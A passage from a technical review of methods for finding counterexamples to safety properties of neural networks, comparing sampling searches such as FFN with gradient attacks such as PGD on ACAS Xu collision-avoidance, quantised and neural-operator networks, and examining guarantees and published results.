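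FFN can run on any network, unlike verifiers such as Reluplex, which split the problem by the states of ReLU neurons. This is less of an advantage over PGD, because backpropagation handles sigmoid and tanh as easily as ReLU. PGD also runs on networks with step functions, but backpropagation returns a slope of 0 for them, so PGD doesn't change the input.

### What RACOS guarantees

Yu and colleagues proved a guarantee for RACOS, the method that FFN adapts. They state it for minimisation, so a search that tries to raise an output would minimise its negative. Let f be the objective and x* an input where f is lowest. The (ε, δ)-query complexity of a method is the number of queries it needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an input where f is within ε of its lowest value. (Here ε is a tolerance on the objective, whereas in FGSM it was the largest change to an input.)

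Under certain conditions, the number of queries needed is at most a polynomial in 1/ε and the number of inputs, multiplied by ln(1/δ), where δ is the risk of failure. Because of the logarithm, reducing this risk from 5% to 0.25% only doubles the limit.

Two of the conditions concern the learned boxes. In each round, a threshold divides the region into a good set, where f is at or below the threshold, and a bad set. The box is an estimate of the good set, so it mislabels any good points outside it and any bad points inside it. Call the inputs within ε of the lowest value the target. The conditions are:

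- The error-target dependence θ must be below 1. It is the largest difference between the share of the whole region that a box mislabels and the share of the target that it mislabels.
- The shrinking rate γ must be above 0. It is the smallest number for which every box is at most γ times the size of the good set.

If a box mislabels 10% of the region, the difference is 0 when it also mislabels 10% of the target and 0.9 when it mislabels the entire target. RACOS makes its cuts at random so that its mistakes don't concentrate on the target. Any positive γ satisfies the condition, but smaller values of θ and γ both reduce the number of queries.

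Yu and colleagues also assume that the learner's error falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of samples. Their last condition is on the objective itself. There must be positive constants L₁, L₂, β₁ and β₂ such that

L₂·‖x − x*‖^β₂ ≤ f(x) − f(x*) ≤ L₁·‖x − x*‖^β₁,

where ‖x − x*‖ is the distance from x to x*. Yu and colleagues call this local Lipschitz continuity, although they require it for every x in the region.

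The right-hand inequality prevents f from jumping up next to x*. Every point within (ε/L₁)^(1/β₁) of x* therefore belongs to the target, so the target can't be vanishingly small. The left-hand inequality makes f rise as x moves away from x*, which also rules out a second input with the same lowest value. If the threshold exceeds the lowest value by a, the whole good set lies within (a/L₂)^(1/β₂) of x*, so good samples are a sign that x* is near.

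### What changes for falsification

A falsifier only needs a value of f low enough to violate the property, even if it isn't the minimum. If the property fails whenever f is at or below some level c, and f(x*) is below c, then ε can be c − f(x*). The target is then exactly the set of counterexamples, and its share of the region is the violating share p. The wider the margin by which a network violates the property, the larger ε is and the lower the limit on queries.

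This also makes some failures of the condition harmless. DNNF's sum s is 0 at every counterexample, so the left-hand inequality fails if there are two or more, but the search succeeds as soon as it reaches any one of them.

The objective still has to match the property. On ACAS Xu property 2, FFN maximises the clear-of-conflict score, so even with a perfect guarantee it would only find inputs where that score is high. Such inputs can be safe, as the earlier table of invented scores showed.

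FFN's changes to RACOS also mean that the theorem doesn't apply to it. The general bound contains 1/(1 − λ), which is undefined when λ is 1, as it is in FFN. Even RACOS with M = 1 doesn't fit the theorem well, because its boxes are line segments and the theorem measures boxes by volume.

### ReLU: a ramp with a flat part

*Reverse Engineering ℓₚ attacks* (2022) explains that a ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and is linear inside each one. There are finitely many linear pieces and they join without jumps, so the slopes have an upper limit. The right-hand inequality therefore always holds with β₁ = 1.

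In the two-input example, the output x₁ + 2·x₂ is highest at (6, 5), and at any other point it is lower by (6 − x₁) + 2·(5 − x₂). This difference is at least the distance to (6, 5) and at most √5 times that distance, so both inequalities hold.

ReLU's flat part can break the left-hand inequality, but only if the flat part is at the lowest value of f. Elsewhere it can stop a gradient-based attack without affecting the guarantee for RACOS. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

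max(0, 10(x − 0.9)).

A single ReLU neuron can compute this ramp. Suppose an output of at least 0.5 violates the property, so the counterexamples are the inputs from x = 0.95 to x = 1. These make up 5% of the input range, so uniform sampling needs 20 draws on average to find one.

The slope is 10 above x = 0.9 and 0 below it. PGD reaches a counterexample from any start above 0.9 but doesn't move from any start below it, so it needs 10 random starts on average. If PGD abandons a start as soon as the slope is 0, these starts take about as much computation as 20 queries, which is no better than uniform sampling. If it runs all 20 steps from each start, they take as much computation as 400 queries.

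The ramp meets the local condition even though it is flat over nine tenths of its input range. Its output is highest at x = 1. On the slope, the output falls short of this maximum by 10 times the distance from x = 1. On the flat part, it falls short by 1, and the distance is at most 1. The condition therefore holds with L₁ = 10, L₂ = 1 and both exponents equal to 1.

A sampler can use the slope without computing it. Samples from the flat part all tie at 0, and any sample above 0.9 ranks ahead of them. FFN's first batch for one input has 30 samples, and about 96% of the time at least one of them is above 0.9.

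A smaller violating region favours PGD, as with NeuralSAT's small network. If the violating level rises from 0.5 to 0.99, uniform sampling needs 1,000 draws, but PGD still needs 10 starts.

### Sigmoid: slopes that round to zero

A sigmoid network is smooth, so the right-hand inequality holds here too. Replace the ramp with the sigmoid

1/(1 + e^(−200(x − 0.95))),

and put the violating level back at 0.5. The counterexamples are the same as for the original ramp, but now the slope is positive everywhere. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so in exact arithmetic it would move towards the counterexamples from any start.

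In single precision, however, the usual way of computing this formula gives exactly 0 for both the output and its slope over roughly the lower half of the range. PGD can't move from there, and a sampler can't rank two samples that both give 0. Double precision would fix both problems in this example, and so would using the sigmoid's input instead of its output.

### Steps: one cliff or many small stairs

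If the output is instead 0 below x = 0.95 and 1 from there upwards, the counterexamples are still the same, but the slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. PGD therefore never moves from its starting point, and it succeeds only when a random start is already a counterexample, which takes 20 starts on average.

Ranking samples doesn't help either, because every safe sample has the output 0. The samples therefore give no information about where to search until one of them is a counterexample.

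FFN can do worse than uniform sampling here. About one run in five finds no counterexample among its first 30 samples. FFN then has to treat one of the tied samples as the best, and shrinks the box around it. If it removes every negative sample, as the description says, it keeps the counterexamples only if it picks the highest sample, a 1 in 30 chance. Otherwise, it spends about 120 more queries on ever smaller boxes before it restarts, which raises the average from 20 queries to around 50.

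No network whose output takes only finitely many values can meet the local condition. The left-hand inequality requires every input other than x* to have a value above the lowest, which means at least the second-lowest value. This contradicts the right-hand inequality, which requires inputs very close to x* to have values below the second-lowest.

The condition is sufficient for the guarantee, but FFN can also succeed when it doesn't hold. Suppose the output is x rounded down to the nearest thousandth, and an output of at least 0.999 violates the property. The slope is again 0 almost everywhere, so PGD needs 1,000 random starts on average. But here the samples have different outputs, and a higher output means a higher x. After 30 samples, the best is typically at about 0.97, and FFN's next box runs from about 0.95 to 1. After another 30, the box covers only the last two or three thousandths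 of the range, so FFN usually finds a counterexample within 90 queries.

Sampling's advantage over the raw gradient is greatest when the network's output has many small steps, and it disappears when the output has a single abrupt step. The number of steps depends on the whole network, not just its activation function.

An attacker who can see inside the network can also get around the step function's zero gradient. The step neuron computes x − 0.95 and then tests whether the result is negative. On the backward pass, a surrogate gradient skips the test and uses the slope of x − 0.95, which is 1 everywhere. PGD then moves towards the counterexamples from any starting point. The forward pass still uses the real step function, so any counterexample PGD reports is genuine.

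### A bound that doesn't need continuity

Han and colleagues criticise how the RACOS analysis uses error-target dependence. They specifically address the bound that Hu, Qian and Yu published in 2017 for SRACOS, the sequential version of RACOS. That bound relies on the same θ and γ.

Every point of the target belongs to the good set, so a box labels it correctly only by containing it. If a box mislabels a share r of the whole region, it can mislabel at most r + θ of the target. It must therefore contain at least

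1 − r − θ

of the target. The 2017 bound divides by a quantity based on this number, minus a further term for uneven sampling. If the result is zero or negative, the bound fails. A small θ doesn't prevent this, because r can still be large.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose the good set fills 60% of the region, the target fills 1%, and the box covers the target exactly. Every sample from the box succeeds, so no box could be better. But the box leaves out the rest of the good set, so it mislabels 59% of the region and none of the target. Both r and θ are then 0.59, and 1 − r − θ is −0.18. If the good set filled 40% of the region instead, 1 − r − θ would be 0.22, although the box would still contain all of the target.

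Han and colleagues replace θ with the shattering rate η, the share of the target that every box is sure to contain. Let v be the largest fraction of the region that any box fills. Leaving aside the samples that start the search, their limit on the number of queries is proportional to

(1/p)·ln(1/δ) / (λη/v + 1 − λ).

The numerator is roughly the number of queries uniform sampling needs, and the denominator is the speed-up. With p = 1/1,000 and δ = 0.05, uniform sampling needs about 3,000 queries. If every box fills 5% of the region and contains half of the counterexamples, the speed-up with λ = 0.95 is 9.55, and the limit falls to about 314 queries. If the boxes contain no counterexamples, the denominator is 0.05 and the limit rises to 60,000.

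This bound requires only that f has a lowest value, so it covers ReLU, sigmoid and step networks. But it doesn't give the size of η for a particular network, and nobody can calculate that without knowing where the counterexamples are. On the single cliff, the samples don't indicate where to put the box. A box placed without that information contains, on average, the same share of the counterexamples as it does of the region. When η equals v, the speed-up is 1, which means the method is no faster than uniform sampling.

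The bound for RACE-CARS, the paper's method with a shrinking region, has the same limitation. In the paper's tests with 50 variables, about 1% of the steps shrink the region to 0.9 of its current width. Over 5,000 queries, that makes about 50 shrinks and leaves the region at about 0.5% of its original width. The paper's formula replaces 1/v with a factor that reaches about 98 in this case. With λ = 0.95 and η = 0.5, the speed-up would be about 46, but only if half of the counterexamples were still inside the final region.

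A weaker guarantee holds for every activation function. If p is above 0, a search that keeps drawing 5% of its samples from the whole region will eventually find a counterexample.

### Defences that hid their gradients

Researchers learned much of what they know about useless gradients from failed defences for image classifiers. Gradient masking means a network's gradients are missing or misleading even though counterexamples exist nearby. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can cause it. Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong, for example because the defence adds a rounding step. Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients often come from running a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next run.

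In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences presented at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed to resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers developed techniques to overcome each kind of masking and showed that such defences can be circumvented.

These results are dated, but they support running a sampler alongside PGD. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong sign of gradient masking is that attacks using only the network's outputs succeed while attacks with full access fail. An attacker with full access has more information and should do at least as well. If FFN finds a counterexample that PGD missed, the user has a reason to check PGD's gradients, step size and loss.

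The absence of such signs is weaker evidence about masking than their presence. Researchers began to use a list of five common signs as a test for masking, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the list doesn't cover every case. The paper studied defences that add random noise to the network. Such noise matters less for safety properties, which concern a fixed function f.

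### Binarised and quantised networks

Masking can also be unintentional. To save memory and energy, engineers often quantise a network, which means rounding its weights, activations or both to a small number of levels. A binarised network is the extreme case, with only two levels. Rounded activations are step functions, so networks that use them are the closest practical test of the claim about activation functions.

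*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) suggests that binarised networks may have two separate kinds of masking. One comes from the jumps. The other comes from large output scores, which can make the slope of the cross-entropy loss round to zero, as they do for DNNF's sum at input A. Output scores in one binarised network were about four times as large as in comparable networks.

Later work found that the problem of scale is easy to fix. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) found that binarised networks looked much more robust than ordinary ones, even against attacks with 20 random restarts. Attacks that used only the networks' outputs did better, a sign of gradient masking. The paper traced the apparent robustness to vanishing or exploding gradients. After these were corrected with a single scaling factor, gradient-based attacks succeeded almost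 100% of the time. Dividing DNNF's last layer by 10, as in the earlier example, works on the same principle.

Attacks that avoid backpropagation can still fail. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) tested ZOO, which estimates slopes by making small changes to the inputs. ZOO very often failed against networks with quantised weights and activations. The Carlini–Wagner attack, using a surrogate gradient called the straight-through estimator, succeeded more often, but when ZOO did succeed, it changed the image much less.

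When an output moves in steps, small changes to the input can give misleading slope estimates, as in the earlier example with steps of 0.001. If ZOO raises x by 0.0001, the output stays the same nine times out of ten, and the estimated slope is 0. The tenth time, the output jumps by 0.001, and the estimate is 10 instead of 1. Changing x by 0.1 would give an estimate of almost exactly 1. FFN has less trouble with small steps in the output because its first samples are far apart.

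The same paper also tested SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which changes all the inputs at once in random directions and estimates a slope from the difference in outputs. Against fully binarised networks, SPSA did better than BIM, the gradient-based attack which takes many small steps. So on such networks, methods that don't use backpropagation can do better or worse than gradient-based attacks, depending on how they choose the points they compare.

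Networks with quantised weights but ordinary activations showed no apparent robustness. This makes sense, because rounding a fixed weight doesn't flatten the output as a function of the input.

Another approach is to attack a smooth copy of the network. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes attackers who compute gradients on the full-precision version of a network and use them to attack the quantised version. It reports that these transferred attacks are often more successful against quantised networks than against dense ones, because the full-precision gradients point in roughly the right direction. A falsifier can do this with little effort when the developer still has the original network, and checking each candidate takes only one query to the quantised network.

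### Neural operators: a recent comparison

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) compares PGD with differential evolution, the population method described earlier. Both were tested on neural operators, networks that predict a whole physical field from boundary conditions. These networks take 102 inputs that describe a heat exchanger (the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall) and predict the pressure and velocity at 3,977 points.

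An attack could replace 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the inputs with values within one standard deviation of their average, and it succeeded if the prediction changed by more than 30%. Although it isn't called falsification, this is an attempt to falsify the property that no such replacement changes the prediction by more than 30%.

The table gives success rates in per cent, with PGD first and differential evolution second.

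| Network | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 0 / 12 | 10 / 16 | 10 / 30 | 36 / 36 |
| NOMAD | 16 / 12 | 30 / 22 | 44 / 50 | 82 / 66 |
| POD-DeepONet | 6 / 34 | 0 / 34 | 6 / 34 | 6 / 34 |
| S-DeepONet | 8 / 26 | 6 / 94 | 22 / 100 | 44 / 100 |

Differential evolution did far better than PGD on POD-DeepONet and S-DeepONet, but PGD did better on NOMAD in three of the four cases. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 test inputs per case, so small differences may be due to chance.

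S-DeepONet is the most relevant network here because part of it uses sigmoid and tanh. Differential evolution succeeded on nearly every input when it could change three or more values. This is good evidence that a search without backpropagation can work well on a network that isn't purely ReLU. (The search ended with up to 50 iterations of L-BFGS-B, which uses slopes, so not every step was free of gradients.)

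Roy and colleagues attribute PGD's poor results to the networks' gradients, describing POD-DeepONet's gradients as piecewise constant and its landscape as nearly flat. But piecewise constant gradients are normal for any ReLU network, including those on which PGD works well. The paper's own measurements also count against this explanation, because they show that the gradients did identify which inputs to change. Roy and colleagues used automatic differentiation to compute each network's sensitivity to each input, and found that almost all of POD-DeepONet's sensitivity was in a single direction. On S-DeepONet, the sensitivities of the heat-flux inputs had a correlation of 0.99 with how often differential evolution chose them.

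PGD was probably not well tuned. It took 100 steps of 0.01, so it could move an input by at most 1, but the permitted range was 2 wide. From a random start, it would fail to reach the better end of the range about half the time. On POD-DeepONet, its success rate fell from 6% to 0% when it could change three inputs instead of one, even though any attack that changes only one input is still allowed when three may change.

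A comparison with random search supports the same conclusion. On POD-DeepONet, PGD changed the prediction by 2% to 6% on average, depending on the number of inputs. Fifty random trials changed it by 5% to 18% and did better than PGD for every number of inputs. A working gradient-based attack shouldn't do that much worse than random search.

The two methods also used very different amounts of computation. Differential evolution could evaluate up to 6,000 candidates when it changed one input and 60,000 when it changed ten, and each attack took 30 seconds to 5 minutes. PGD took about 4 or 5 seconds on three of the networks. Roy and colleagues report about 50 milliseconds per gradient step, so 100 steps take about 5 seconds, which leaves hardly any time for restarts. In 5 minutes, PGD could have made about 60 runs of 100 steps.

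Roy and colleagues argue that gradients are slow to compute here because the network has 15,908 outputs. They report that a forward pass takes 2 milliseconds and a gradient step takes 25 times as long. But the attack maximises a single number, the relative change in the prediction, so one backward pass is enough. Bolte and colleagues proved that this takes at most five times the arithmetic of a forward pass, however many outputs feed into that number. The rest of the gradient step's time is probably software overhead. On S-DeepONet, PGD took 52 seconds, and Roy and colleagues attribute the delay to an incompatibility with a software library.

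The results show that differential evolution is a good choice for networks like these when many queries are available, but not that a well-tuned gradient-based attack with the same budget would fail.

### A search without gradients that needs ReLU

Some methods avoid gradient steps but still depend on the activation function. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) search the network's linear regions. The network is linear within each region, so the attack can solve for the best point there instead of approaching it in small steps, and then continue in other regions.

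On Duong and colleagues' small network, a linear-programming solver searches the region where both hidden neurons are active and directly finds the best corner, (1, 2). PGD gets stuck in the flat region, but the solver-based attack can move on to another region.

Croce and Hein's attack improved on the Carlini–Wagner attack, then considered the best at finding small changes, in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%. They expect defences that interfere with slopes to have less effect on their attack because it relies on the geometry of the regions. A follow-up, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), found that some regions are large enough to contain images that look quite different, so one solution can cover a long distance.

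The method is gradient-free in that it doesn't follow the slope step by step, but the coefficients of each linear formula are the gradient in the region where it applies. It also requires the weights and the set of active neurons, whereas FFN needs only outputs. A sigmoid network has no such linear regions to solve.

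## Evidence from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs

Das and Mohalik tested FFN only on ACAS Xu. They tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six properties on a single network, for a total of 186 property-network combinations. They repeated the search 100 times with different random seeds, on a laptop with a 1.6 GHz Intel i5 processor.

They compared FFN's times with those of two verifiers, nnenum and Neurify. The nnenum verifier passes whole sets of inputs through the network and splits a set whenever a ReLU neuron could be either active or inactive. Neurify computes bounds on the outputs and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. They did not compare FFN with uniform sampling or with a gradient-based attack.

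FFN found no counterexamples to property 1, which holds on every network. The table shows some of the combinations where FFN succeeded, with average times in seconds.

| Property | Network | FFN samples | FFN | nnenum | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2_7 | 36 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2_9 | 2,012 | 0.5 | 50 | 6 |
| 2 | 3_2 | 18,921 | 5 | 13 | timeout |
| 2 | 1_2 | 35,872 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
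| 2 | 1_6 | 69,740 | 19 | 29 | 33 |
| 3 | 1_7 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 2_9 | 22,643 | 5 | 0.1 | 6 |

The full list has 43 combinations, and FFN was faster than both verifiers on 38 of them. nnenum was faster on property 2 for network 1_2 and on property 8, and it tied with FFN on property 2 for network 1_4. Neurify was faster on property 2 for networks 3_4 and 4_1. (nnenum's 0.1 seconds on property 8 is odd, because its other times are all at least 0.7 seconds.)

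### How much faster FFN was

Das and Mohalik report that FFN was often faster by orders of magnitude. On property 3 for network 1_7, it took 7 milliseconds and nnenum took 0.7 seconds, a 100-fold difference, but FFN needed only one query. A query usually takes FFN about 0.2 milliseconds, so nearly all of the 7 milliseconds must have been start-up time. nnenum's 0.7 seconds was probably mostly start-up time too, since it took about as long on many of the other easy combinations of property and network.

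FFN's advantage is smaller in total time. Over the 43 combinations, FFN took about 42 seconds and nnenum took about 204, roughly five times as long. Five combinations account for 39 of FFN's 42 seconds, so the total depends heavily on a few hard cases.

The comparison supports running a quick search before a proof attempt, but any other quick search might have done as well as FFN.

### The easy cases

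Six of the 43 combinations are properties 3 and 4 on networks 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9. FFN needed an average of one sample on each, so most or all of the input region must violate the property. These cases therefore can't be used to tell which search method is better.

Katz and colleagues had left these three networks out when they tested properties 3 and 4. The networks apply when loss of vertical separation is still a long time away, so "clear of conflict" is probably sensible advice even with an intruder directly ahead.

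The other easy cases are in property 2, which accounts for 36 of the 43 combinations. On 19 of these 36, FFN needed fewer than 150 samples on average. FFN draws its first batch of 150 samples uniformly from the whole region, before it has learned anything, so many of these runs succeeded by uniform sampling alone. On network 2_7, the average was 36 samples, which suggests that about one input in 36 is a counterexample. At that rate, the first batch would contain no counterexample only about 1.5% of the time.

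Another eight networks needed between 170 and 318 samples, or about two batches. FFN's learning could therefore have made much difference only on the remaining nine property 2 networks and on property 8.

### The hard cases

Network 1_6 was the hardest case on the list. FFN needed 69,740 samples on average, or about 465 batches. Under the published pseudocode, shrinking the box until every side is tiny takes about ten cuts per input, or roughly 50 batches for five inputs, so a typical success came after several restarts. If FFN instead removes every negative sample in each round, as the paper's text describes, its boxes shrink faster and it must have restarted even more often.

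The paper is inconsistent about whether FFN restarts when its box becomes tiny. The experiments must have used restarts, because a search that stopped at the first tiny box could hardly have used 69,740 samples.

FFN restarted often on this network, which means that most of its boxes narrowed to an area without counterexamples or missed the ones in it. This may be because FFN's objective for property 2 can rank safe inputs above counterexamples.

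Das and Mohalik do not report what share of inputs violate the property on network 1_6, so it is unclear whether learning helped there at all. If one input in a million is a counterexample, uniform sampling needs a million samples on average, and FFN needed less than a tenth of that. If the share is one in 50,000, uniform sampling would have needed fewer samples on average than FFN did.

### The cases left off the list

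Das and Mohalik list a combination only if FFN succeeded in more than 90 of its 100 runs, and they average the times over successful runs alone. On network 1_6, FFN succeeded 96 times, with an average of 19 seconds, and failed four times after 60 seconds each. Including the failures, it took about 21.5 seconds per counterexample.

The correction is small here because the 90% rule excludes the cases where it would be large. A search that keeps restarting has roughly the same chance of success in every second. If it would take m seconds on average with no time limit, the chance that it is still running after 60 seconds is e^(−60/m), which is 10% when m is about 26. The rule therefore excludes any combination on which FFN would need more than about 26 seconds on average.

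How many cases the rule excluded depends on how many networks violate property 2, and the published counts disagree:

- Katz and colleagues found 35 violations among 36 networks, from 2_1 to 5_9.
- Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecAttack*, another version of the *DeepOpt* and *SpecRepair* paper, also give 35 for these networks.
- Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, give 34, and their list also starts at network 2_1.
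- Das and Mohalik give 43 among all 45 networks, and say that FFN and nnenum agree on every one.

Most of the difference comes from the number of networks. Katz and colleagues did not test property 2 on the first nine networks, and FFN's list includes three of those (1_2, 1_4 and 1_6).

The figure of 43 for property 2 still appears too high. In the 2025 verification competition, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 47 of the 186 combinations, and the other 139 hold. Properties 3 and 4 account for three counterexamples each and properties 7 and 8 for one each, which leaves 39 for property 2. FFN's list also has exactly 43 entries across all properties (36 + 3 + 3 + 1), so 43 may be the total for the whole list, reported by mistake as the number for property 2.

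If there are 39 violations, the list omits three property 2 networks and property 7, so FFN would have been reliable on 43 of the 47 violated combinations. If the paper's own figure is right, the list omits seven property 2 networks. In either case, Das and Mohalik say that FFN also found the missing counterexamples, but they don't report how many of the 100 runs succeeded.

The smaller disagreement, between 34 and 35, could come from rounding or slightly different input bounds. The two papers share two authors, but the later one doesn't explain the change. A published counterexample for the disputed network would settle the disagreement, because it could be checked with one query.

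### An unexplained result for property 10

FFN's table of run times also appears to include property 10 on network 4_7, with 100 successes in 100 runs and 44,043 samples, but it gives no time. This result is missing from the comparison with nnenum and Neurify. It also conflicts with the text, where properties 7 and 8 are the only ones violated among the last six.

Das and Mohalik mention elsewhere that FFN takes 4.5 hours to run "450 ACAS Xu instances", which is all ten properties on all 45 networks, so the result may come from this wider experiment. The standard version of property 10 covers only network 4_5, where it holds. A violation on 4_7 would not contradict the result for 4_5, because the property was not designed for 4_7.

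The running time suggests that there were many such results. In 4.5 hours, or 16,200 seconds, at most 270 searches can run for the full 60 seconds, so at least 180 of the 450 must have stopped early. Only 47 of the standard combinations have counterexamples, so at least 133 of the searches that stopped early were on other combinations. If FFN restarted whenever its box became tiny, a search could stop early only by finding a counterexample. Most of these counterexamples would then violate properties on networks the properties were not written for, and would provide little evidence about whether the system is safe.

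### Sampling speed and batching

In the longer searches, FFN drew about 4,500 samples a second on network 1_2 (35,872 in 8 seconds) and on property 8 (22,643 in 5 seconds). It was slower on network 1_6, at about 3,700 a second.

This is slow for such small networks. Each has about 13,000 parameters, so 4,500 queries need about 59 million multiplications. In theory, one core of the laptop's processor can do about 25 billion multiplications a second, each with an addition. FFN ran at about 0.2% of that rate. The pseudocode runs the network on one input at a time, so most of the time probably went on the overhead of each call.

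Batching, or running many inputs at once, would reduce this overhead. If a batched program reached a tenth of the core's theoretical speed, it could run about 200,000 queries a second, more than 40 times as many as FFN. The 69,740 samples for network 1_6 would then take about a third of a second instead of 19 seconds.

A current data-centre graphics processor can do tens of trillions of multiplications a second, but these networks' layers of only 50 neurons make it hard to use efficiently. If it reached 1% of 30 trillion multiplications a second, it could run more than 20 million queries a second on these networks. These figures are estimates.

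Higher query speeds can help uniform sampling more than FFN. FFN has to finish one batch before it can choose the next box, so a single search can't use millions of queries at once, although a program could run many searches side by side. Uniform sampling has no such limit. If only one input in a million is a counterexample, uniform sampling is unreliable at FFN's original speed, because it could draw only 270,000 points in 60 seconds. At 200,000 queries a second, it would find a counterexample in about 5 seconds on average.

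Batching also speeds up PGD, because its runs from different starting points are independent. A run of 20 steps takes about as much computation as 40 queries, so the same laptop core could complete about 5,000 runs a second. With five inputs and a fast program, a simple method with many attempts may therefore do as well as a more elaborate one. FFN's times from 2021 are no longer a good guide to how long any of these searches should take.

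### Results with SHGO

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues searched the same networks with the optimiser SHGO (simplicial homology global optimisation). SHGO samples points across the region and joins them into a mesh of triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, to approximate the objective. It then uses the mesh to choose where to start local searches.

The full method found counterexamples in every combination of network and property believed to be violated, including 35 for property 2 and one each for properties 7 and 8. A single pass of SHGO missed the counterexamples for properties 7 and 8, as well as those for the five property 2 networks mentioned earlier. The full method adds starting points in areas where the scores are close to a violation. FFN did not reliably find the counterexample for property 7. SHGO searched using the satisfaction function rather than a single score, but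 the two searches also differ in other ways, so this result doesn't prove that the objective made the difference.

The running times are harder to compare. In *SpecRepair*'s experiments, searching for counterexamples took a median of 6.5 seconds per repair, out of about 300 seconds in total. FFN's median on property 2 was about 0.03 seconds. But FFN stops at the first violation, while *SpecRepair*'s search continues to the lowest value it can find, because a clear violation is more useful for retraining. A repair can also involve several searches, and the processors were different.

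On property 2, SHGO found deeper violations than both differential evolution, the population method described earlier, and basin hopping, which alternates random jumps with local searches. SHGO also needed few queries, but differential evolution took the least time. Differential evolution might therefore be the best choice of the three for falsification alone, where any violation is enough.

A further experiment tested whether network 2_2 was robust, meaning that a small change to an input must not alter the advisory. SHGO generally needed fewer queries than the attacks HopSkipJumpAttack and DL2 when the permitted change was small. The result for DL2 is less informative because Bauer-Marquart and colleagues stopped it after 1,000 queries, although it could need 3,000 to 50,000.

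To test the effect of network size, they also trained six networks on HorizontalCAS, a similar collision-avoidance problem, with 25 to 1,000 neurons in each of five hidden layers. Every method they ran found counterexamples to properties 1 and 2 on all six. SHGO's running time grew only slightly with the number of neurons, much less than that of the other methods, which included two verifiers. Each query takes longer on a larger network, but unlike many verifiers, a sampler doesn't have to track which neurons are active.

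### A gradient-based attack that failed

Boetius and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison between a sampler and a gradient-based attack on ACAS Xu. They studied repair, in which a program searches for a counterexample, retrains the network to remove it and searches again. For property 2, they tried two falsifiers before calling a verifier:

- BIM, which in their version makes ten gradient-based searches from random starting points, with the optimiser Adam choosing the steps.
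- SpecAttack, the search by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, with a local optimiser called SLSQP (sequential least squares programming).

BIM generally found no counterexamples, so Boetius and colleagues left it out of their ACAS Xu results. SpecAttack found counterexamples and was about ten times as fast as the verifier. The gain for the whole repair was less clear, because SpecAttack's counterexamples sometimes led to more rounds of retraining or made the final proof slower.

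SpecAttack used gradients too. Boetius and colleagues chose SLSQP because the networks' gradients were available. The main difference between the two searches was that SpecAttack sampled the region before choosing where to start, while BIM started from ten random points. The result is therefore stronger evidence for choosing starting points carefully than for avoiding gradients.

BIM's failure is also surprising because counterexamples are easy to find on many of these networks. On network 3_9, FFN needed 35 samples on average, so about one random input in 35 is a counterexample. Ten random starting points would include one about a quarter of the time, before any gradient step. FFN's list has 33 property 2 networks from 2_1 onwards, and if its sample counts are a fair guide to the share of inputs that violate the property, ten random points should include a counterexample on about three of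 them. BIM's gradient steps seem to have added little or nothing.

One possible cause is the units of the inputs. In the region for property 2, the distance can vary by about 4,800 feet, while each angle can vary by only 6.3 radians. Adam moves every input by a similar amount per step, whatever the size of its slope. Unless the program rescales the inputs, as DNNF does, a step that suits the angles would barely change the distance. Boetius and colleagues do not report the step size or say whether BIM rescaled its inputs. The slopes may also lead to low points of the satisfaction function that are still safe, in which case ten starts may be too few. At the batched speeds estimated above, thousands of starts would take about a second.

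### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares FFN with PGD or uniform sampling on the same networks. NeuralSAT's published results don't separate the effect of its sampler from that of PGD. Shriver and colleagues used DNNF to run gradient-based attacks on ACAS Xu, but their study did not include FFN.

A fair test would give every method the same objective and the same amount of computation, counting a gradient as about two queries. It would also measure how often each method succeeds on each of the 47 violated combinations. The most informative combinations would be the five where FFN needed more than 10,000 samples (property 2 on networks 1_2, 1_4, 1_6 and 3_2, and property 8) and those left off its list.

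At 200,000 queries a second, a uniform baseline of 100 million draws would take a little over eight minutes per combination. If one input in ten million is a counterexample, those draws would contain about ten, enough for a rough estimate of how many draws uniform sampling needs on average to find one. Anyone could then compare that estimate with FFN's published sample counts.

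## Evidence as the number of inputs grows

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, while a network that reads camera images can have tens of thousands. Shriver and colleagues ran gradient-based attacks and a random fuzzer, TensorFuzz, on the same problems across this range. Their results show how an unguided search performs as the number of inputs grows, but they may not apply to FFN, which chooses its test inputs differently from TensorFuzz.

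### The DNNF study

Using DNNF, Shriver and colleagues ran TensorFuzz and five attacks on classifiers: FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and an attack based on the optimiser L-BFGS. Each had up to an hour per problem on eight processor cores. The attacks used the default settings of a standard software library. PGD restarted from new random points until it succeeded or ran out of time, while the other attacks ran once.

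On ACAS Xu, the DNNF evaluation used the 37 problems that remained after excluding those known to hold. TensorFuzz did better on these than any of the gradient-based attacks. Together, the falsifiers found three violations that the verifiers missed, although the verifier Neurify was often faster. DNNF's objective may have hindered the gradient-based attacks, because the slope of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero when the sum s is large. TensorFuzz wouldn't have this problem, since it only checks whether an input is a counterexample.

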